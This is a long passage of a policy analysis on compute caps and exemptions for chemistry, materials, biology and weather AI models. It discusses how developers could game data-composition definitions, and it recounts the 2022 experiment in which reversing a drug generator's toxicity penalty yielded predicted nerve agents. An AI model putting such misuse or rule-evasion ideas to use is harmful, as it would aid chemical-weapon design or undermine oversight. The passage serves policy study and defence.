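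Such models are not equally dependable. *UniFFBench* (2025) compares UMA and other force fields with laboratory measurements. The models' raw speed differed by a factor of four, but their practical efficiency differed by a factor of more than 53 because some failed to complete many simulations.

Generators propose new structures. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner, 2023) describes Microsoft's generator for inorganic crystals. The model starts from a random arrangement of atoms and adjusts it step by step into a plausible crystal that meets the user's requirements, such as strong magnetism without scarce ingredients. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) uses MatterGen to look for useful forms of hafnium zirconium oxide, a material for computer chips. Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, instead alters known crystals to produce candidates,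 uses a neural network to pick those likely to be stable, and checks the picks with DFT calculations.

Drug designers use both predictors and generators. Boltz-2, an open model that MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predicts how a candidate drug fits a protein and how strongly it binds. A generator can propose molecules for a predictor like Boltz-2 to score.

### How much compute they need

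Wood and colleagues estimated that they could spend around 10^22 FLOP on pre-training UMA, which would cost about $20,000 at the prices used earlier. They give only the order of magnitude, and the shortcut rule does not help to refine it. UMA's largest version has 700 million parameters, and the training data contain about 50 billion atoms. Counting each atom as a token, one pass through the data would take:

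6 × (700 × 10^6) × (50 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about one-fiftieth of the estimated budget, and even three passes would fall far short of it, probably because the model applies many of its parameters to each pair of neighbouring atoms. In Meta's speed tests, each atom had about 50 neighbours within range.

Larger training runs would probably help only if the developers also had more data. In experiments between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, Wood and colleagues found that errors fell predictably as compute rose. But their models began to memorise the data after too many passes, so they trained for only two or three. Every size of their UMA model did so well on a popular benchmark for finding stable crystals that Wood and colleagues expected little gain from larger models. Chemists can produce more data by running more DFT calculations if they have the computers, whereas weather modellers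 cannot add to the weather that has already occurred.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a force field with a hundred times UMA's compute. UMA is at the lower edge of the supervised range in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### The toxicity experiment

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new technologies could affect weapons treaties. For the 2021 meeting it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to explain how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's scientists had never considered the question. Their molecule generator normally rewards molecules likely to treat a disease and penalises toxic ones. To prepare the talk, they reversed the penalty so that it rewarded toxicity.

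In less than six hours, the generator proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' scoring threshold. They included known nerve agents that were absent from its training data and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 to warn others in their field, but withheld details of the method. In his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers cut more details, and asks whether the paper should have been published at all.

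The paper mentions only an "in-house server". According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the computer was a Mac from 2015. Even a fast Mac of that age could not perform more than about 10^13 operations per second, so six hours gives at most:

10^13 × 21,600 ≈ 2 × 10^17 FLOP

This leaves out any earlier training of the generator. But *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a blog post critical of the study, estimates that someone could convert ordinary drug-design models to this purpose in a few hours with about $100 of cloud computing. At 2026 prices, that buys about 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

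| Computation | Compute, in FLOP | Compared with a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity experiment, six hours on a 2015 Mac | At most 2 × 10^17 | More than 4 million times lower |
| $100 of rented chips in 2026 | 5 × 10^19 | 20,000 times lower |
| Pre-training of Meta's UMA | About 10^22 | About 100 times lower |

A government would need to set a threshold of around 10^17 FLOP to cover the experiment. That much compute costs about 20 cents, so the rule would also cover models that students train for homework.

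### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so nobody knows how many are as poisonous as the software predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, argues that the study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug generator. That finding would be serious even if most of the molecules turned out to be harmless.

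To turn a molecule that really is toxic into a weapon, an attacker would still have to make it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it. The experiment tested none of these steps. Von Csefalvay adds that an attacker has little need for new poisons because existing ones are deadly enough. He also expects existing treatments for nerve agents to work on new ones that act in the same way. He therefore thinks an AI-designed chemical agent is very unlikely ever to be more than a theoretical threat.

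Part of this judgement has become outdated since 2022. Von Csefalvay wrote that no model could reliably assess whether a molecule was practical to make, and that models did not help anyone avoid controlled ingredients. The OPCW now reports that AI tools can suggest ways to make a molecule, choose the reagents and improve the reaction conditions, work that used to depend on long experience. It recommends that its staff consider using such tools to look for routes to chemical weapons that avoid controlled ingredients, so that inspectors know where the gaps are. However, the OPCW also counts access to ingredients and equipment as barriers, and software does not supply either.

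### Consequences for caps and exemptions

An exemption from a compute cap affects only chemistry models above the cap. Small models are already below it, so someone with a 2015 Mac can run the same experiment whether or not chemistry is exempt. The experiment therefore does not show that chemistry models are too dangerous to exempt. Even UMA, whose training runs Meta called the largest to date, used a hundredth of the compute the cap allows.

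There is also little reason to expect larger narrow chemistry models to be more dangerous. A larger force field calculates energies more accurately, but inaccurate energy calculations rarely hold an attacker back. Toxicity predictors learn from scarce laboratory measurements, so extra compute probably adds little. Chemistry therefore seems to fail Heim and Koessler's first condition for a field-specific threshold, that more compute must mean more risk.

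A chemistry threshold copied from the biological one would do little good. At 10^23 FLOP, it would be ten times UMA's training compute and would cover neither UMA nor the toxicity experiment. The first model to cross it would quite likely be a force field for batteries or catalysts.

Compute is a better guide to chemical risk in general-purpose models than in specialized ones. A capable chatbot can help an inexperienced user by explaining why a reaction failed. The OPCW notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, is concerned that such models could make chemical weapons easier to design. General compute thresholds already cover the largest of these models. An exemption for "scientific" models could remove a large chatbot from that coverage if its developer had trained it further on chemistry papers.

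The other danger of a general exemption is that it may remove more than the compute limit. If a law excludes scientific models entirely, their developers may also escape duties unrelated to size, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or checking who uses a model. Those duties could apply to a model that generates toxic molecules but is too small for a compute cap to cover. A drafter who exempts a scientific field should therefore state that the exemption lifts only the compute limit.

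Under a 10^24 cap, chemistry models are so far below the limit that they do not need even that much at present.

### Controls on access, orders and ingredients

Developers can control who uses a model. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that Urbina and his colleagues recommended offering such models through an online interface, so that the owner can limit what users do, and setting up a hotline for reporting suspicious work. The OPCW suggests that vendors verify users' identities, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Some vendors now check users very little or not at all. These measures also don't work for open-source tools, which people run on their own computers.

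*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes adding noise to the sensitive part of a dataset, so that scientists can still share the rest and train models on it. Developers can also leave out hazardous data, but this may work less well for chemistry than for biology. Evo 2 performs poorly on the viruses that its developers excluded from its training data, but the drug generator produced nerve agents that were absent from its own. Wood and colleagues rely on something similar for UMA, explaining in a single sentence on misuse that they trained it on datasets designed for beneficial purposes. This is weak protection, because the drug generator was also trained mainly on drug-like molecules.

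An attacker who has a design still needs to make the substance, and many companies make molecules to order. In 2022 Urbina and his co-authors called this business "poorly regulated", with few if any checks on new, extremely toxic molecules. A company can compare each order with a list of banned chemicals, but a newly designed poison won't be on the list. The OPCW warns that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be as lethal and fall outside current controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, listed or not, while allowing permitted purposes such as medicine, but the staff who handle orders still need some way to recognize these unlisted chemicals.

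Toxicity predictors could help screen orders. Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmless orders a year, and its software correctly clears 87% of them. The software would flag the other 1,300, including some for cancer drugs, many of which are toxic by design. A chemist would need to review about five flagged orders every working day, which seems manageable for a company of that size.

Governments can also control ingredients. EU law bars the general public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. These rules apply no matter how the buyer found the recipe. But the OPCW points out that purchases give only a partial picture once someone can design a molecule on a screen and have a remote automated laboratory make it. Customers of these "cloud laboratories" need not handle any chemicals or equipment. The OPCW cites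 a RAND study that found 15 organisations offering such services, few enough for governments to contact each one and agree on how to check customers and their orders.

None of the OPCW's 16 recommendations involves a compute limit. Under them, the OPCW would keep a list of vendors of AI tools for planning synthesis, monitor the development of automated laboratories, and work with governments on warning signs of misuse, such as anonymous access for sensitive queries. These steps are sensible, but the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it depends on governments and vendors to act.

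### Materials and weapons

Materials models raise fewer concerns, and those concerns involve different weapons. Someone could search for more powerful explosives much as the company searched for poisons. Nuclear engineers need alloys and ceramics that withstand heat, radiation and corrosion. Governments also control exports of some high-strength metals and fibres because missiles and uranium centrifuges use them.

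The evidence for these risks is much weaker. No well-known experiment on materials is comparable to the one on toxicity, so the concern rests mainly on analogy. A country that wants a nuclear weapon usually has the most difficulty obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, and a better alloy would not solve that problem. Terrorists can do great harm with ordinary explosives. UMA's training data also leave out the radioactive elements, so the model would predict the properties of nuclear fuel poorly.

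UMA makes it difficult to treat materials as leniently as weather while being stricter with chemistry, because Meta trained it on molecules, crystals and catalysts together. Without further training, it often matched or beat models that specialise in one of these. If developers continue to combine the two fields, drafters will have to specify how an exemption for materials applies to mixed models. Explosives cause a similar problem, since most are molecules and would fall under chemistry.

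### Disputed discoveries

Some of the best-known claims about the benefits of materials models are in dispute. GNoME's developers announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some of the announced structures contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

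A robotic laboratory at Berkeley drew similar criticism. Its team reported in 2023 that the laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that it had made none. In many cases, they argued, the laboratory had probably produced a known compound whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the software had predicted.

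The models can still be useful despite both disputes, since even an unreliable list can save a chemist time. But the difficulty in both cases was making a material and identifying it, and a larger training run would not have solved that. A compute cap would therefore probably harm materials science less than one would expect from the headline numbers.

### The burden on ordinary research

A government would be wrong to treat every chemistry model with suspicion because of the risks in chemistry. The same tools have many ordinary uses, and hardly any of them involve poisons. Wood and colleagues tested UMA on finding catalysts, on materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air, and on how much a drug molecule must bend to fit its target. Force fields are also useful for studying new battery materials.

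Von Csefalvay fears that publicity about lethal molecules will produce rules that hold back research without making anyone safer. In his view, a state or a well-funded group already has the scientists and laboratories it needs, so no interface or ethics course will stop it. This is a good argument against relying on controls to stop a government, but it is weaker for an individual or a small group, who might have to buy the molecule from a company that could refuse. Ekins, who helped raise the alarm, also wonders whether restrictions on AI would become part of a broader attack on science.

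Licensing might hurt laboratories with little money most. Hlozek, Duran-Frigola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the AI Divide in Drug Discovery*, report that many African research centres have yet to adopt AI tools that are routine in rich countries. They think suitable models could transform research there on neglected infectious diseases, if funders also invest in equipment and training. A large drug company can hire someone to apply for licences, but a university group in Cape Town or Nairobi may have nobody to spare. If a government required a licence for every chemistry model, such groups would need one before they could start work, whereas most of them would rarely notice checks on orders for suspicious molecules.

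## Defining a domain-specific model by its training data

A compute rule for a field such as biology or weather has to specify which models it covers. The obvious way is a data-composition test, which classifies a model by the share or amount of its training data that comes from the field. The 2023 US executive order used such a test when it applied a lower compute threshold to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The order defined 33 terms, but not "primarily" or "biological sequence data".

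"Primarily" could mean more than half of the training data, or just more than any other type. *SciReasoner* (2025) presents a model for several sciences. Protein data makes up 33.1% of the model's training corpus, more than any other type but well short of half.

"Biological sequence data" is also ambiguous. It must include strings of DNA, RNA and protein letters, but it might not include the three-dimensional protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from, or a sentence describing what a protein does. The order defined a broader term, "omics", which covers the molecules that make up a cell, but the threshold does not use it.

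### How the unit changes the share

Even a precise percentage is ambiguous until the drafter specifies what it is a percentage of. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 3 billion proteins and 500 million English documents. Each protein has 200 amino acids, and the model reads each amino acid as one token. Each document has 2,000 tokens of about four letters each. The developer trains the model on the proteins three times and on the documents once.

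| Unit | Protein | Text | Protein's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 3 billion | 500 million | 86% |
| Storage | 0.6 terabytes | 4 terabytes | 13% |
| Tokens in the dataset | 0.6 trillion | 1 trillion | 38% |
| Tokens processed, counting repeats | 1.8 trillion | 1 trillion | 64% |
| Compute, if both use the whole model | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 64% |
| Compute, if proteins use a separate part with 4 billion parameters | 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 26% |

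The model is mostly biological by three of these measures and mostly text by the other three. Total training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP in either design, so whether the developer had to report the model under the order would depend only on the unit used to measure the training data.

Tokens have a further problem, because the developer chooses how to divide the data into them. DNA has no spaces between words. A developer can therefore treat each letter as a token, cut the sequence into pieces of fixed length, or let software learn which pieces are common, as *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains. SciReasoner's developers turned 200 billion DNA letters into 30 billion tokens, which made up 18% of a corpus of 166 billion. With one token per letter and everything else unchanged, DNA's share would have been:

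200 ÷ (166 − 30 + 200) ≈ 60%

Storage is probably the worst unit, particularly for an exemption for weather models. At four bytes per value, one of GraphCast's snapshots of the atmosphere takes up about 0.9 gigabytes, so 330,000 hourly snapshots take up about 300 terabytes. The 15 trillion tokens of text used to train Meta's Llama 3 chatbot model take up about 60 terabytes. A developer who combined the two datasets could claim that 83% of the resulting chatbot's training data was weather data, even if training hardly used it.

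Compute spent on each type of data seems the best measure of its share of training. The threshold is already set in operations, and the developer can calculate the amount from its training logs. The measure isn't perfectly neutral, since a token of protein and a token of text don't carry the same amount of information. A developer could also raise DNA's share by splitting sequences into smaller tokens, but it would have to pay for the extra operations.

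### The mixed-data gap

Epoch AI noticed a more basic problem soon after the order came out. The roughly 7 billion sequences in the main protein databases average around 200 amino acids each:

(7 × 10^9) × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12, or 1.4 trillion tokens

A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could include every known protein, and biology would still make up only 14% of the data. The compute spent on biology would be:

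14% × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is fourteen times the order's biological threshold and more than was used to train ESM3. The developer would still not have had to report the model, because it was not primarily biological and its total training compute was below 10^26 FLOP. In principle, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP, 49% of it on biological sequences, could have used nearly 500 times the biological threshold on those sequences without meeting either reporting threshold.

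How good such a model would be at biology is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks it might match or exceed smaller models trained only on biological data. Peppin and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which general models struggled to outperform specialised ones. The gap in the law is clear, but neither source tests a mixed model of this size, so how much the gap matters in practice is still unknown.

### Galactica and later mixed models

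Mixed models existed before the order. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented *Galactica*, a language model for science that Meta trained on papers, textbooks, computer code, chemical formulas and biological sequences. It has 120 billion parameters, and its training covered 450 billion tokens, a little over four passes through the data. By the shortcut rule, that training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

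Papers made up 83% of Galactica's training corpus. UniProt and RefSeq, its main collections of protein and DNA sequences, made up about 0.7%, so training on them took only around 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about one-fiftieth of the biological threshold, so Galactica would be outside the rule whether officials looked at the share of sequence data or the compute used on it. Its developers deliberately kept the share low, using about half a million of the 227 million proteins available, because they did not want the model to learn sequences at the expense of language. They wrote that later work could relax this limit.

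Galactica is a more worrying case for exemptions. If scientific papers count as scientific data, nearly all of its training data was scientific, and it would easily qualify for an exemption based on the share of such data. But it also outperformed two general language models of the time on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks, averaging 48.7% against 43.4% for OPT and 42.6% for BLOOM. It did worse on some of the tasks, such as understanding proverbs and recommending films. Still, it was clearly a general language model, because a model trained on scientific papers learns English as well as science.

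Developers have since built more models that mix fields. *Lost in Tokenization* (2025) mentions NatureLM, which is trained on proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, and Intern-S1, a larger model with separate components for different kinds of scientific data. Protein, DNA and RNA make up 67% of SciReasoner's corpus, so a majority test would class the model as biological even though another 30% is chemistry.

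### Majority share

A majority test is easy to explain and works well for models trained on one kind of data. If biological models face a stricter threshold, the test may wrongly apply it to a broad science model like SciReasoner, if the model is large enough, because sequences make up two-thirds of its data. The test also misses a much larger chatbot trained on far more sequences if they make up less than half of its data.

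Requiring a minimum share of domain data works even worse for an exemption. Suppose the general cap is 10^24 FLOP and weather models may use up to 10^25. A developer could use 51% of that on weather and 49% on text, so the language training would take 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the general cap. Raising the required share to 99% still leaves 10^23 FLOP for text, about the level at which the European Commission starts to treat language models as general-purpose. If the exemption has no upper limit, a developer could train a chatbot of any size by making the weather run large enough to keep text at 1% of the total.

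### Compute spent on the field

The drafter can instead count only the operations used to train on the field's data. A biological threshold would then apply to any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on biological sequences, whatever else it was trained on. This closes the gap Epoch AI identified, because adding text to the training data does not reduce the compute used on biological sequences.

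A drawback of this test is that it covers many general models. A developer training with 10^25 FLOP would reach the threshold by using 1% of that compute on sequences, and for a model the size of Grok 4, 0.02% would be enough. The test adds little for developers of the largest models, who would have had to report under the order anyway. The new reports would cover models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. Some would be chatbots with little skill in biology, whose developers would have to file an unnecessary notice. That seems acceptable for a reporting duty, but not for a ban. The test also misses small tools such as RoseTTAFold.

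This test does not work by itself for an exemption, because a developer can use a great deal of compute to train a model on weather data and just as much to train it on text. The rule also has to limit the compute used for training on everything else.

### A ceiling on text and code

The most important limit on an exempt model's training data is on language and computer code, because models usually gain general ability from them. Yudkowsky's suggested exception for biology similarly ruled out training on internet text.

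A sensible limit on the text and code used to train an exempt model would be 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone train a model without supervision. The exemption would then allow no more language training than anyone may already do unsupervised. That is still a substantial amount. By the shortcut rule, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Galactica took about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and when asked to write out well-known scientific equations it got 20.5% right, compared with 8.9% for OPT, a general model more than a hundred times its size. A stricter limit of 10^21 FLOP would still leave room for labels and short descriptions. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on one pass through all of Galactica's annotated protein entries would take about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

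A limit on training text wrongly excludes models whose developers need many written descriptions, such as a protein-design model that takes requests in English, although inspectors may be right to be suspicious of those models. It also wrongly admits models that gain broad skills from video, recorded speech or practice in computer games. It can't identify a model's field either, since a weather model and a virus model may both be trained without text.

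If a stricter threshold applies to biological models, the definition of such a model should not limit how much text its training data can contain. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the threshold by adding more text.

### A list of permitted data

An exemption can also list the data a model may be trained on. A weather exemption might allow measurements of the air, oceans, ice and land surface, together with reconstructions of past conditions. Training on any other data would disqualify the model, so the drafter would not have to think of each type to exclude, such as speech, video or games.

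A list of allowed data types would sometimes exclude honest developers, because scientists keep finding new uses for data. A list that allowed only reanalysis data would have excluded WeatherNext 3. Officials would need a quick way to add new types. They would also need to describe the data's contents, not just its format. A developer can feed a DNA sequence to a model either as ordinary text or as a separate type of data, so a ban on "text files" might exclude genomes. Allowing "images" would also let in photographs of book pages.

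When a list of data types determines which models face a stricter rule, developers have a reason to avoid the listed types. If the list included DNA but not protein, a developer could translate genes into the proteins they code for and train on those instead. This translation is routine and is how most protein databases get their entries. Even familiar words can be hard to define. An entry in US export rules uses the word "gene" without defining it. When asked what it meant, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the definition depends on the context and that it was considering whether to publish guidance. The bureau also set no minimum length, although the health department had recommended 200 DNA letters as a threshold for checking DNA orders.

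For most known models, these tests agree.

| Model | Mostly biological sequences | Over 10^23 FLOP on sequences | Under 10^22 FLOP on text and code | Only biological data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evo 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Galactica | No | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI's hypothetical mixed model | No | Yes | No | No |

The order's vague wording therefore did little harm in 2023, when most large biological models learned from sequences alone. It would matter more if developers built very large models that mixed sequences with other data. A drafter worried about misuse should count the compute spent on the field, so that mixed models are covered. An exemption needs the list to identify the field and the text ceiling to limit any text included as labels.

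### How easily developers can manipulate the definition

Peppin and colleagues object that officials often define a biological model by the percentage of biological data in its training, which developers can easily manipulate. They are clearly right about a test of whether most of the data is biological. If officials count the tokens in the dataset, a developer can lower the biological share by adding a huge collection of text and hardly training on it, which costs almost nothing.

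Manipulation is more expensive if officials measure each type of data by the compute used to train on it. A developer who spent 2 × 10^23 FLOP on proteins would need to spend slightly more than that on text to make biology a minority of the total. At the prices used earlier, the extra training would cost about $400,000, which is a lot to pay to avoid filing a report. But some developers want to train on text anyway so that users can give instructions in English, and they would avoid the report at no extra cost.

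Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds against a similar charge by arguing that a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold usually ends up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. This is a good defence of a limit on total compute, but not of a limit on biology's percentage of the training data. A developer can halve that percentage by adding enough other data to double the total, and the model still learns from every biological sequence. Their argument does apply to a limit on compute spent on biology, because the only honest way to stay below it is to train less on biology.

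Developers can still lie about what their data contain. They could label pathogen genomes as soil bacteria to avoid a stricter rule, or label text as sensor readings to gain an exemption. Rewording the definition will not prevent this, so officials would have to inspect samples of the data.

### Papers, annotations and synthetic data

Many training examples combine a field's data with ordinary text. A typical protein entry in Galactica's corpus contained the amino-acid sequence, a paragraph on the protein's function, references to papers and a list of important sites. For about a third of the entries, the developers also rewrote the description as a question and answer. Taylor and colleagues report a single token count for the whole collection, so an outsider cannot tell how much of it was sequence and how much English.

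The protein part of SciReasoner's training corpus has 55 billion tokens, but its developers gathered about 40 billion tokens of protein sequences. They also added written descriptions of proteins and summaries of medical papers, which may account for some of the difference. If the entire difference were text, more than a quarter of the "protein" data would be English.

The simplest solution is to resolve doubtful cases against the developer's interest. Under a stricter rule for biological models, officials would count the whole protein entry as biology unless the developer separated the parts. Under an exemption, they would count the whole entry as text. Classifying the same entry differently under the two rules looks inconsistent, but it gives developers a reason to keep proper records.

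Scientific papers are text, whatever their subject, so an exemption should count them against the text ceiling. A stricter rule for biological models should not count them as sequence data, because a chatbot trained on a medical library would then be classified as a biological model. Governments may well worry about chatbots that explain laboratory methods, but general thresholds and capability tests suit that problem better than such a rule.

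Synthetic data written in English should count as text, even if they are entirely about chemistry, because they still teach a model to write English. For example, SciReasoner's developers asked a language model to write templates that turn facts about structures into English sentences, then used the best templates to produce training data in bulk.

Excluding all synthetic data from an exemption would be a mistake, because much of the data that biologists and weather forecasters use is not directly measured. Laboratories had measured about 213,000 protein structures when Epoch AI counted them, while a single database of AI predictions held 214 million. The ERA5 weather dataset is also partly the output of a physics-based model.

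### General models trained further on one field

Data-composition tests are most likely to fail when a developer starts from an existing general model. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) describes LOGOS, which began as a general language model and was then trained on 44.87 billion tokens of data on proteins, antibodies, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials. LOGOS is entirely scientific if officials count only this additional training data, but the scientific share falls to about 0.3% if they also count the base model's training data, assuming it was as large as Llama 3's.

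Officials deciding on an exemption should therefore consider all the data the model was trained on, including data used by earlier developers. If the base model's developer has not published what data it used, the applicant cannot show that the model is narrow, and officials should refuse the exemption. This may be unfair to a university that cannot get the records, but the university could still train a new model from scratch or use the general model under the general rules.

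A stricter rule can misclassify models in a different way. Suppose a student takes a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it for one more day on proteins. The original training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If officials count the compute from all of the training but calculate the share of biological data from the last day alone, the result will appear to be a biological model trained with seven times the order's threshold. Officials can avoid this by counting only the compute used on biological sequences, from the start of training. LOGOS would also stay below 10^23 FLOP on that measure, since one pass through its scientific data would take only about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP even with 100 billion parameters.

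Some developers combine two trained models. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) connected Qwen3, a general language model, to a small version of ESM3 that turns proteins into numbers. It kept ESM3's parameters fixed and trained only a connecting layer and a small set of additional parameters on the language side. This took little compute, but the combined system has Qwen3's language skills and ESM3's knowledge of proteins. A rule has to add up the training data of every component, or a developer could assemble a general system from parts that each look narrow.

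### Tests of output, purpose and ability

Drafters can also define a class by what its models produce instead of by their training data, as the EU's test for general-purpose models partly does. Output is simple to check and harder to dispute than the contents of a large dataset, and it correctly separates Galactica from a weather model.

An output test is weak because almost any kind of output can encode language. A sequence of four DNA letters has 256 possible combinations, enough to represent every letter, digit and punctuation mark in English. A developer trying to evade a cap could convert books into this code, train a "genome" model on the result and translate its output back into words. Few developers would do this to avoid a reporting requirement, but a cap gives them a much stronger motive. An output test for an exemption therefore still needs a check on the training data. For a stricter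 rule on biological models, an output test would also be too broad, because many ordinary chatbots can write a protein sequence.

A test based on declared purpose is the easiest to apply. Peppin and colleagues recommend focusing on models that developers build or adapt specifically for biology, rather than on all general models. This would include a language model further trained for a risky biological task, even if biology is a tiny part of its data. But if a declaration were enough on its own, developers would declare whichever purpose suited them. A declaration is most useful as a promise that officials can enforce. If a developer declares a weather model and later sells it as a chatbot, officials can punish the false statement without proving what was in the data.

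Measured ability is closest to what governments care about. The order's general definition of a dual-use foundation model included it, requiring that a model perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it would. The model also had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. A model like Evo 2, trained only on DNA, could arguably fail the "broad data" condition, which may be why the order's temporary thresholds applied to "any model" above them.

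Heim and Koessler accept that ability is a better guide to risk than compute, but note that it is much harder to measure and that an initial filter has to work early. The training data usually exist before training starts, when the model has no abilities to measure. Under a cap, this is the strongest argument for a data-composition test, despite the test's faults. Ability tests can then check the result as training proceeds. If a model supposedly trained only on protein data begins to answer questions in English, inspectors have good reason to stop the run and recheck the data.

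## How an exempted model can become a general one

The developer of an exempt model, or anyone who downloads its parameters, can train it further. Suppose the general cap is 10^24 FLOP and weather models may use up to 10^25. If weather training also prepares a model to learn language, the exemption lets a developer lawfully do part of a language-model training run that the general cap forbids. Otherwise, the developer still has to do all the language training.

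### How researchers measure transfer

Transfer is the saving in data or compute that a model gains on a new task from earlier training on a different one. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, proposed a way to measure it. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and others on ordinary text first and Python afterwards. For each model that started on text, they worked out how much additional Python a fresh model of the same size would have needed to do as well. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

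effective data transferred = k × (Python characters)^α × (parameters)^β

For text followed by Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python would gain:

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 1.4 × 10^8 characters

By the formula, the earlier text was therefore equivalent to nearly 500 times as much Python as the model saw, and in the experiment itself the figure was closer to 1,000. With 30 million characters of Python, the formula gives only about 11 times as much, so earlier training helps most when data for the new task are scarce. A developer trying to get round a cap has plenty of text but is short of permitted compute, so the relevant measure is the share of the text training that the earlier training can replace.

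Hernandez and colleagues also tested only Python as a target, and a saving from text to Python does not imply a saving from weather to English. Earlier training can even reduce performance. When Python data was plentiful, their smallest models did worse after starting on text than models trained only on Python, as if the earlier training had made them harder to change. They thought larger models might behave differently.

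*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which predicts the error directly:

error = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of earlier training and f is the amount of data for the new task. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. As p grows, the term with A shrinks towards zero but G stays the same. If this formula holds, a developer cannot keep replacing English with weather data, because beyond some point additional exempt compute has almost no benefit. A drafter would want to know G for models trained first on scientific data and then on English.

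### Language models that start on other data

In several recent experiments, researchers trained models on artificial data and then on English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 1 billion parameters on strings of brackets. Every opening bracket had a matching closing one, but the pairs could cross. They then trained the model on web text. A model trained only on web text took 1.63 billion tokens to reach the same error that this model reached after 1.10 billion, which is 33% fewer, even counting the roughly 30 million tokens of brackets.

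In tests on a smaller model, training on about 30 million tokens of brackets worked best, and training on them for longer made the model worse at learning English. Training on random strings instead left it worse off than no preparation.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on grids of cells before training them on text. The cells change step by step according to a rule, as in the Game of Life. Each sequence had a new rule, which the model had to infer from earlier steps. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on 98 billion tokens of text. It matched the final result of a model trained only on text after about 61 billion tokens of text, so it learned 1.6 times as fast. Reasoning improved much less. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 1.6 billion parameters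 solved 37.9% within 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% without the grids.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of similar size. Simple algorithms generated 0.1–0.3% of the training data, and models with up to 1.3 billion parameters then needed only 55% of the usual text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics.

These are real savings, but a developer doesn't need an exemption to get them. The preparation in Lee and colleagues' largest experiment took:

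6 × (3 × 10^9) × (164 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

At the prices used earlier, that costs about $6. It replaced roughly 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP of text training, over 200 times as much. Anyone may do this under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so an exemption helps only if far more non-language training saves much more text training. Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit of most of their grids levelled off, but the benefit of the simplest kind, with two possible states per cell, kept growing.

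Two things could change this conclusion. First, nobody knows whether the pattern holds at the cap. The largest of these text runs for which a total can be calculated, Lee and colleagues' 98-billion-token run, used about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/500 of the cap. Second, Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train models almost entirely on artificial data and add a small, carefully chosen collection of text at the end. If that worked, most of the compute behind a general model would involve no language, and a rule that counted only compute spent on text would miss it.

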